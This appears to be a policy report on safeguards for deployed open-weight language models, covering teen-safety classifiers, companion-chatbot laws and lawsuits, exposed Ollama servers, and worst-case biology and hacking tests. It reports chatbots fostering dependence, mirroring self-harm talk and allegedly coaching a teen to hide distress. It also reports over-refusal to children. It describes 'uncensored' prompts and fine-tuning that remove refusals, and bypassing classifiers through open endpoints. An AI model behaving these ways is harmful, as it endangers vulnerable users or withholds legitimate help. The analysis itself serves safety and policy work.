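*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that intervenes before the model replies. One component keeps a profile of the user, including age, mood and family situation. Another compares the message, the profile and the conversation so far with 36 written descriptions of risks. If a risk applies, a third component rewrites the message to remove the dangerous assumption while keeping the legitimate question, and adds guidance for the model. A teenager who asks how to lose five kilos by Friday might get an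 answer about eating well before a big event. In 276 three-turn conversations, the share of harmful replies fell from 17.1% to 5.3%, averaged over nine models. The system doesn't change the model's weights, so a small deployer could add it to an open model such as gpt-oss-20b, one of the nine tested. The study left the wider trade-off between reducing harm and being useful to later work, so it is hard to say how many good questions the rewriting would spoil.

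Human review handles hard cases best but costs the most. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, 10,890 flags take about 180 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. A second, more careful classifier can shorten the queue, as in the two-stage checks OpenAI runs on its own services. If the second classifier confirmed 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would get 855 real cases and 999 false alarms, which is about four people's work. It would also wrongly dismiss 45 real cases that the first classifier had caught. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower model after the reply has gone out, so that users don't have to wait but the company can still step in. This suits problems that develop over several conversations, but it may be too late if the reply contains a starvation diet.

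### Dependence that builds up over weeks

Neugnot-Cerioli, chief scientist at everyone.ai, compares two chatbot replies to a teenager who has had a fight with a best friend who gets jealous. Both advise talking when everyone is calm and suggest much the same words. One adds only a mention of a trusted adult, while the other claims that it went through the same thing at that age and says "I'm here with you". A content filter would allow both replies, and a single evening of the warmer kind is unlikely to hurt anyone. The worry is that by the sixtieth such evening, the teenager will have stopped calling the friend.

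*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and to manage their feelings. It separates overreliance, a pattern of behaviour, from the harm that may follow, such as neglected friendships. Checks on single responses can overlook this risk because it builds up over exchanges that are each harmless. The classifier in the worked example could therefore have perfect recall on harmful messages and still detect none of the dependence.

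everyone.ai has written a separate policy that addresses part of this gap. In OpenAI's announcement, Neugnot-Cerioli described it as an initial behavioural policy on risks like exclusivity and overreliance. Exclusivity here means that the chatbot presents itself as the teenager's special confidant, or draws the teenager away from other people. OpenAI's six policies mostly concern what a conversation is about, whereas a behavioural policy concerns how the chatbot treats the user. Her report lists the kinds of cue involved: claims to have feelings, an invented past, declarations of friendship or loyalty, and approval in place of honest feedback. It grades replies on a scale from tool-like to relationship-like instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe.

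Such a policy can reduce replies that encourage dependence, because a reply like "nobody else understands you" can be recognized from a single message. It cannot detect whether a particular teenager is already dependent, because the signs appear over many messages, in how often and how late the teenager chats and whether they still mention friends.

Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the evidence behind the policy is mostly expert agreement. She cites research in which people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, but loneliness may also lead people to chat more, and studies of adults may not apply to teenagers. Still, the models cannot be relied on to respond safely. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test of seven leading chat models, every model responded unacceptably to the same three prompts, including one about emotional dependency and discouraging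 outside help.

Other researchers are building classifiers that read more of the conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) staged multi-turn conversations with AI companions in 1,300 settings, located the turn at which each failure occurred, and trained a guard on the results. The guard was substantially better at detecting relational harms. SaplingGuard carries a risk detected in one turn forward to the next, so that a vague follow-up such as "and how long would that take?" is judged in context. Both work within a single conversation. To follow a teenager over weeks, a deployer would have to keep the conversations, or a running summary of them, and search them for signs of attachment. Some parents might object to this monitoring of their child's private life more than to the chatbot itself.

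### Users of unknown age and weaker languages

Teen policies protect teenagers only if the app applies them to teenagers. A homework app can apply them to everyone, because it can assume that all its users are pupils. A general chat app would lose adult users if it did the same, and children's messages often give no hint of their age.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) measured how much chat models' answers improve when the models are told that the user is a child. The researchers wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models, most of them open-weight. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With no sign that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the researchers added one standing instruction, saying that the assistant was responding to a child aged 7 to 11, every model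 scored above 3.8 and the average gain was 1.67 points.

That instruction is a policy prompt, the easiest opt-in safeguard to add, and it made a large difference. The scores slightly overstate its effect on safety, because graders marked answers down for being pitched at adults, the most common fault when the models had no indication of the user's age. An encyclopaedic answer to "how are babies made?", for example, is unsuitable for an eight-year-old but not dangerous.

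To use the instruction selectively, a deployer needs to know or guess which users are children. OpenAI added age prediction to its own products, but it does not come with the weights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, accurate prediction relies on monitoring how people behave, so collecting less data to protect privacy means missing more of the younger teenagers.

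Safety classifiers can also perform worse in languages other than English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on conversations in English and ten African languages, using policies based on questions from local doctors, teachers and other experts. It scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 when the conversation and policy were both in English, 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 78 when both were. The larger version scored 95, 81 and 52 under the same conditions.

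These results matter for the teen policies, which OpenAI invites deployers to translate. They suggest that a company with Swahili-speaking pupils would do better to leave the policy in English until it has tested a translation. However, the conversations were not about children, and machine translation may account for some of the drop, although the researchers discarded the worst translations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* gives figures for several languages, but only for ordinary chat, not for classifying messages under a policy. The app's chat model can also perform worse in other languages. Arif and colleagues found that several of the smaller open models gave noticeably worse answers to children's questions in Urdu than in English.

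### Users in crisis

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reports, from court filings in his family's case, that the system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted anyone. OpenAI controlled both the model and the classifier that flagged the messages. The arithmetic in the previous section holds only if detecting harm prevents it. For that, the deployer must have decided what happens after a flag, whether or not a companion-chatbot law requires a response.

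A bare refusal is a weak answer to someone in distress. When Arif and colleagues gave the models no sign that a child was asking, 84% of replies to self-harm questions were refusals without adequate guidance. Some companion apps make the opposite mistake. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) simulated 1,674 exchanges between vulnerable users and Replika, a popular companion app, and found that Replika frequently mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm and food restriction. An output check could catch replies like these, but the deployer would need a better reply to replace them.

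Existing classifiers are not designed to detect a child's disclosure of abuse. Egal and Taskin give the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. They examined 17 sets of safety categories, including those of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, and found no category for a child revealing that someone else is hurting them. The categories cover child abuse only as something a model must not encourage or a user must not seek.

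They also sent five invented messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies asked the gentle, open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The chatbots did best on the message in which the child reported abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm in that case.

A deployer could write the missing category into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in an afternoon, but deciding what to do with the flags would take longer. Blocking the message would silence the child. Children also often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so most flags would be false alarms, and reporting them all would overwhelm child-protection services with ordinary family arguments. An alert to a parent might reach the person responsible for the harm. Chat models on their own handle this last problem badly. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies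 to questions where a parent or relative might be causing the harm, and only 31% clearly pointed the child to an adult outside the situation.

### Medical advice and personal data

Bad medical advice is difficult for a guard classifier to catch because the harm depends on whether the advice is true. Llama Guard's category, as Egal and Taskin quote it, covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", so it includes both the right dose of paracetamol and a dangerous one. A deployer can either block the whole category, including the good advice, or switch it off and leave all such advice unchecked. In the test by Yu and colleagues, existing classifiers missed more than half of the exchanges involving misinformation or inappropriate advice, while YouthSafe missed 4%. That is encouraging, but advice that is unsuitable for a teenager is probably easier to spot than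 a wrong dose.

An app may reveal personal information about someone else, which an output check can stop if it recognises the information as private. A child may also type in a home address, which is already on the company's computers by the time the output is checked. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service missed more than 84% of the exchanges that posed a privacy risk, Aegis missed 60%, and YouthSafe missed 16%.

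Some safeguards against other harms put children's privacy at greater risk. Human reviewers read what children have written in confidence. A profile like SaplingGuard's records a teenager's family circumstances, personality and state of mind. A breach at a company that keeps such a profile for every pupil could expose more than a breach at one that checks each message without storing it.

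## Deployers who leave safeguards out without meaning harm

Under Premise 3, the homework company has a reason to run its safeguards, but people neglect many things they have good reason to do, such as replacing smoke alarm batteries. Well-meaning deployers might leave out a safeguard because they have never heard of it, can't spare the money or time, find that it keeps blocking harmless messages, or are the only ones using the model.

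### Why a well-meaning deployer might have no filter

A programmer can build a chatbot on open weights without learning that guard classifiers exist, because the app works without one. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, since a deployer who would have wanted a classifier is likely to keep one that is already connected.

Cost is harder to deal with because a guard classifier needs its own memory and computing power. OpenAI built the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on gpt-oss-20b, so a company that runs gpt-oss-20b on one 16-gigabyte machine would need roughly twice the hardware to add the classifier. Delay may bother the company even more. Chat apps usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but they can't do this if the classifier has to check the whole answer first. If the model takes eight seconds to write an answer, the student sees nothing for eight seconds plus the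 time the check takes. The company could check the answer in pieces, but the classifier would then judge each piece without knowing how the answer ends.

Wrongly blocked messages give deployers a reason to remove a filter they have already installed. In the earlier example of an app with a million messages a day, the classifier flagged about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one it caught. Deployers are also more likely to hear about wrongly blocked messages than about harmful ones the filter missed. A pupil who can't ask about a massacre for a history essay complains to the teacher, who complains to the company, but a pupil who asks for a starvation diet and gets one has no reason to complain. A company that judges its filter by complaints will therefore tend to loosen it too far.

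People who run a model only for themselves often don't need a filter. Someone who uses a model on a laptop to summarise their own notes has no other users to protect, and a violence filter may get in the way of a novelist writing a murder scene. Leaving out the filter starts to matter when someone else can use the model, such as a child who shares the laptop or a stranger on the internet.

### A scan of 175,000 exposed machines

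Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from that computer. An owner who wants to reach a home computer from a phone might open Ollama to the internet by changing one setting. Anyone who finds the address may then be able to use the model, often without a password.

Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to look for machines in this state. Their 293-day scan, described in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama and reachable from the public internet. Each machine that answered could return a list of its models and their capabilities. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. Nearly half of the machines listed tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

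The total is much larger than the number of machines that were steadily available. The researchers saw 36% of all the machines only once. About 13%, or some 23,000 machines, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

At least 201 machines, about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" prompt, a standing instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only prompts that appeared in a machine's replies. An owner can also get the same result without a prompt by downloading a model that someone has already trained not to refuse.

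These figures do not show why anyone set up a machine this way. The owner of an "uncensored" model may be a fraudster or a novelist tired of refusals. The researchers explain how attackers could use the machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, but they did not measure how much harm people did with them. The count also does not cover guard classifiers, which a deployer usually runs in separate code between the user and the model, where a scan for Ollama would not find them. The 175,000 machines therefore cannot be counted as 175,000 unprotected apps. The scan also missed every private machine whose owner kept the default setting.

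The scan does show that many people let strangers reach their models, probably often by mistake. Such an owner may have skipped the filter because nobody else was using the model, which was sensible until strangers could reach it. Even a careful deployer can make this mistake. If the homework company ran its model through Ollama and left the connection open, an outsider could bypass the app's classifiers by sending messages straight to the model. A password would probably protect an exposed machine more than a better classifier would, and SentinelLABS recommends the same authentication, monitoring and network controls that protect other servers.

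### Losing safety while improving a model

A deployer can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards without meaning to. The homework company might do this by training its tutor on marked essays. Tse and colleagues classify this as an accident risk, citing 2023 research by Qi and others in which training on even commonly used datasets had this effect. The company has little reason to suspect a problem while the tutor's feedback on essays is improving.

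Making a model smaller might have a similar effect. Many people store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. In the SentinelLABS scan, 72% of model formats used about four bits per weight and 19% used 16. Tse and colleagues list this kind of compression among the changes developers should test safeguards against. Deployers can also test for themselves by running the same harmful requests before and after every change. The test messages that come with OpenAI's teen safety policies would work for this.

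Fixes reach deployers slowly because the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Many deployers also start from a version that a third party has fine-tuned and re-uploaded, so they may inherit a weakness that neither they nor the original developer introduced.

### Turning an option into a default or a duty

More deployers will run a safeguard if it comes already connected, or if somebody can penalise them for leaving it out. Either change increases r in the earlier formula, H × (1 − r × c), where r is now the share of deployers who run the safeguard.

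Suppose 100 apps would each give 1,000 harmful answers a year without checks, and 30 of them run a classifier that catches 80% of those answers. The total is then 76,000 harmful answers a year. A better classifier that catches 95% would reduce the total to 71,500, while getting another 60 apps to run the old classifier would reduce it to 28,000. Wider adoption would help less than this if the apps without a classifier were used less or had safer users, and more if they were the riskier ones. Still, when few deployers run a safeguard, getting more of them to run it can prevent far more harmful answers than making it more accurate.

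Hosts are in a good position to do this because one host's decision can cover thousands of apps. A host can connect a classifier for customers who have never heard of one and spread the cost among them. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining places to monitor use once a developer has published its weights. But not all hosts impose filters, and NVIDIA, as noted earlier, advises customers of one FLUX model to add their own. A customer who dislikes a host's compulsory filter can also take the same open-weight model to a laxer host or run it on a rented machine, which isn't possible when only one host has the model.

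A default that customers can switch off may therefore protect more people than a strict filter that drives them away. But it does little about deployers who have decided against the safeguard because of its cost or the requests it wrongly blocks. Lawmakers have begun to impose legal duties on these deployers.

### California's law and its successors

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, places its duties on the "operator", whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A company that builds a companion app on downloaded weights is an operator, just like one that uses a closed model. A developer that only publishes weights apparently is not, so the duties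 fall on the business that can run the safeguards.

SB 243 has requirements for all users and further ones for children:

- The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was.
- It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
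- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027 it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

The law does not mention guard classifiers. But an operator can't refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts without some way of detecting those thoughts, so in practice the law requires some kind of input check. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

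It is unclear whether the homework app is a companion chatbot under SB 243. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Even without that exemption, a tutor that answers algebra questions and stores nothing about the pupil would probably fall outside the definition, but one that stores details of a pupil's quarrel with a friend and asks about it a week later might be covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers, particularly general-purpose ones.

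The rules for minors also gave operators a reason not to find out a user's age, because the rules applied only when the operator knew it. California's second law, SB 1119, removes that incentive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Apps will mostly determine age by reading a signal from the phone's operating system.

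The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more specific than SB 243. An operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging disordered eating or self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Several of these rules concern the dependence that content filters tend to miss, so an operator could install Llama Guard with its standard categories and still break the law.

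The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The clause that deletes SB 243's rules for known minors is not delayed. Read literally, this seems to leave California without the old or the new rules on sexual material and break reminders for six months, though the self-harm protocol remains in force.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures that year. By 1 September, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws, most of them in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends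 in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define chatbots more broadly than the other states, as systems that simulate human conversation, so the homework app is more likely to be covered there, subject to exceptions for narrow uses. Most states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors, which a company can show it has taken by running and testing its checks. But Connecticut forbids offering a chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. That test would be much harder for a deployer to pass, because every classifier misses something.

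New York added a stricter law on 28 October 2026. It bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human, and requires providers to check users' ages and then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Penalties could include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

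| | SB 243 (California) | Adam's Law (California) | New York's October 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| When the rules for children apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | To every user, unless the operator determines ages | The user is under 18, with age checks required |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | Public prosecutors and harmed children | The state attorney general |
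| What a violation can cost | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent and $15,000 if intentional, plus damages to harmed children | Damages, closure of the chatbot, destruction of data |

### Lawsuits and liability so far

SB 243 has no role for public prosecutors, so enforcement depends on injured people and their lawyers. At least two families have brought claims under it. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, the family of a 13-year-old girl sued Google on 4 November 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. A month later, another California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz. Barmann's *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (2026)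 reports her allegation that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026) adds that the girl allegedly indicated early in the chats that she was under 13, and that the app continued with sexually explicit conversation anyway.

No court had ruled on the allegations in either complaint by early December 2026. If the claim about PolyBuzz is true, the app had the information it needed to protect the child but did not use it.

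State governments have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI on 8 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot-harm case by a state. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection laws. A deployer that complies with SB 243 can still face claims like these, because the law expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. The two families also allege negligence and product defects.

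An opt-in safeguard could matter in a negligence case even if the deployer never installed it, because the claim depends largely on whether the deployer took reasonable precautions. A deployer that left out a free, well-known classifier would find it harder to argue that protecting its users was impractical. Installing the classifier, testing it and keeping records would give the deployer evidence to show the court. Courts have yet to settle how much weight to give such evidence in cases about companion chatbots, but the risk of liability gives deployers a financial reason to look for safeguards they might otherwise never hear about.

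Deployers cannot easily shift responsibility to whoever supplied the model. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies which license a chatbot may have little insight into its capabilities or control over its design, which adds to their legal risk. A deployer of open weights, however, can test and change everything, so it has a weaker excuse for failing to do so. Tse and colleagues regard it as unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. For accidents in a companion app, the California laws at least identify the operator as the one to sue.

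### Whom the duties reach, and what they cost

Legal duties work best on businesses that can be found and have money to lose. Adam's Law could make a missing safeguard expensive even for a small company. If an app negligently lacked a crisis protocol and a court counted 200 children as affected, the penalty could reach $1 million. That would probably persuade a company to add a protocol it had left out to save on computing power. Prosecutors will also be able to act without waiting for an injured family to sue.

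A person who runs a model alone at home is not an operator under either California law, because they offer it to nobody. Lawmakers had good reason to leave such people out, since most of them endanger no one. But the laws also don't cover the few who want to do harm, and there is often no practical way to find them. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the exposed machines, depending on the method, and concluded that authorities can often observe activity but not identify the person responsible. Even when they can identify the person, there is no hosting company that could switch off a machine on a home network.

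Small deployers have reason to worry about the cost. In a California State Assembly analysis of AB 2023, a companion bill to SB 1119, the American Innovators Network objects that the rules impose disproportionate costs on startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego objects that they do not go far enough. OpenAI supported Adam's Law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), but a company of that size can pay for lawyers and age checks far more easily than a three-person startup. A startup with users across the country also has to follow a different law in each of a dozen states.

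Until 2032, California exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from commissioning the independent safety audits. This saves startups considerable money, but the threshold is so high that it probably exempts most companies that build companion apps on open weights. An independent auditor might notice that a company's latest round of fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals, but an exempt company has to discover this itself.

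The remaining duties apply to operators of every size, and include a risk assessment, parental controls, and testing the app's design with children and parents every two years. Ready-made policies and classifiers make some of this cheaper, which is a good reason to publish them. A small company can also avoid most of the duties by excluding children, since it then only has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Excluding children is the right outcome for an app with sexual role-play, but it may be a loss for a careful general-purpose chatbot, because some of the teenagers it turns away will go to a less careful app.

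## Weapons, cyberattacks and abuse imagery produced by people who hold the weights

The chatbot laws do not cover someone who runs a downloaded model alone at home, and usually that is fine. The exceptions are people who want help to make a weapon, break into a computer network or produce sexual images of children. Like fraudsters who hold the weights, they will leave any opt-in safeguard off. The harm depends on how many such people there are and how much a model without safeguards adds to what they can already do. Both vary a great deal between the three crimes.

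### How closed services guard against weapons misuse

Developers of the strongest closed models treat biological weapons as one of the gravest forms of misuse. Many have published safety policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model passes a set level of dangerous ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that nearly all of these policies set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks.

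*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle dangerous biology questions, reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic has evidence that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but places the model below its threshold for helping experts with new ones.

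Suppose a customer of a closed service starts with ordinary questions about growing bacteria and, over several weeks, moves towards asking how to make a disease spread more easily. Classifiers check each message. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists real-time classification among Anthropic's safeguards, along with restrictions on using Claude in high-risk areas such as biology. If each question looks innocent enough to get through, the company can still review the whole account, notice where the questions are heading and close the account. The customer may then try to open another, which is a reason to check identities. Zhang cites Anthropic's identity checks for Claude as an example.

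Developers cannot apply classifiers, monitoring and bans to everyone after publishing a model's weights, because these safeguards all require control over access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models.

A developer can publish a classifier as a file, but anyone who holds the weights can ignore it. Monitoring and bans are measures a company applies to its own customers, so a developer cannot release them as files.

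### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with it after removing its safeguards. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. But a determined attacker would use an altered version, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

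The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a copy. The researchers then took the attacker's role. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to almost zero while it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They left guard classifiers out of the design because this attacker would not run one.

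The biology evaluation used four sets of questions. One covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Another covered tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up from practice and colleagues. The remaining two asked the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of these, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that did not appear online, so the model could not look up the answers.

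On the questions about creating a threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The altered model scored above 20%, the researchers' rough estimate of an expert's score, so the released model was much more capable than its zero suggested. The model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The researchers compared these scores with those of a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High level. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web.

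The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, then tested it on professional-level ones. Any improvement was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of mistakes such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach too early.

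OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available without substantially advancing it. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

That conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, but some of the evidence was weak. The researchers gave special training to gpt-oss but not to its open-weight rivals, so they probably exaggerated its lead, which would make releasing it look riskier than it was. They may also have understated the risk in other ways, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and a real attacker might find better methods. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and no volunteers attempted laboratory work with the model's help. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show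 a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the one before, could bring open-weight models to the High level without any single release looking like a big step. They thought even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued.

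### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines reported results for the Inkling models it had trained to comply with harmful requests. On tasks related to weapons and hacking, these models gave people no ability to cause harm beyond what they could already get from existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, an outside organisation, also looked for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities in Inkling before its release and found none that would meaningfully raise the risk.

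This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines announced its conclusion without scores, so readers can tell only that the altered models did about as well as other open-weight models, not whether they did well or badly. The company also describes training its models to comply, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss both to comply and to become better at biology, as a well-funded attacker would presumably want to do.

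The standard of comparison had also risen, because the open-weight models available by July 2026 were much stronger than those OpenAI had used a year earlier. A model that added nothing to what was already available in 2026 could still have given more dangerous help than any model a person could download in August 2025. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling is not at the frontier and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer.

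### Newer tests of biology questions

SecureBio's 2026 benchmark, BioTIER, measures how readily models answer dangerous biology questions. It consists of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Of these, 249 ask for information that a model should give to nobody, 149 concern research that could be misused and that a model should discuss only with verified researchers, and 144 are harmless. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, so the open-weight models gained little usefulness by refusing less.

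The prompts for verified researchers require someone to check who is asking, and better refusal training cannot do that. A closed service can check when a customer signs up, but when a model runs on a laptop, the only evidence is the user's own claim.

Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, the developer of a closed model can also change its safeguards for everyone after release. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added refusals at the service level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no loss on the harmless ones. Central control can also weaken safeguards. Over the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts.

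The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the other test in July, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, whereas the American models ran with their developers' safeguards in place. The results are therefore a fair comparison of what a member of the public can get from each model, but not of the companies' refusal training. CAISI added that people who hold the weights can remove GLM-5.2's refusals altogether, so its results give a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

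Neither test checked whether the answers were right. SecureBio counted refusals, and CAISI measured how fully the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, so a confident but wrong answer would count as dangerous. These tests show that open-weight models have weaker safeguards, but they provide little evidence of how much closer the models would bring anyone to a weapon. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is more informative on that question, though it is more than a year old. Chemical weapons have received less attention in this work. OpenAI limited its study to biology and hacking, and SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemistry later.

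SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that rarely refuses. This is probably right about a patient attacker who knows the alternatives. But safeguards on closed models still protect against misuse of the newest abilities during those four months, and against people who never think of switching models.

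### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

Researchers can test hacking more directly than weapons work, because they can build a practice network and let a model attack it. AISI did this with GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

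AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as breaking codes and finding flaws in websites, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI also tested the models on long attacks against simulated company networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was not at the frontier even when it came out.

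The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. The table gives AISI's estimates, based on the developers' advertised prices. A "token" is a word or part of a word. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | Weights | One network attack of 100 million tokens | One short task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
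| First | GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker who runs a model privately would buy or rent hardware, so the real cost could differ a lot from these prices. Still, costs at this level are unlikely to stop many people.

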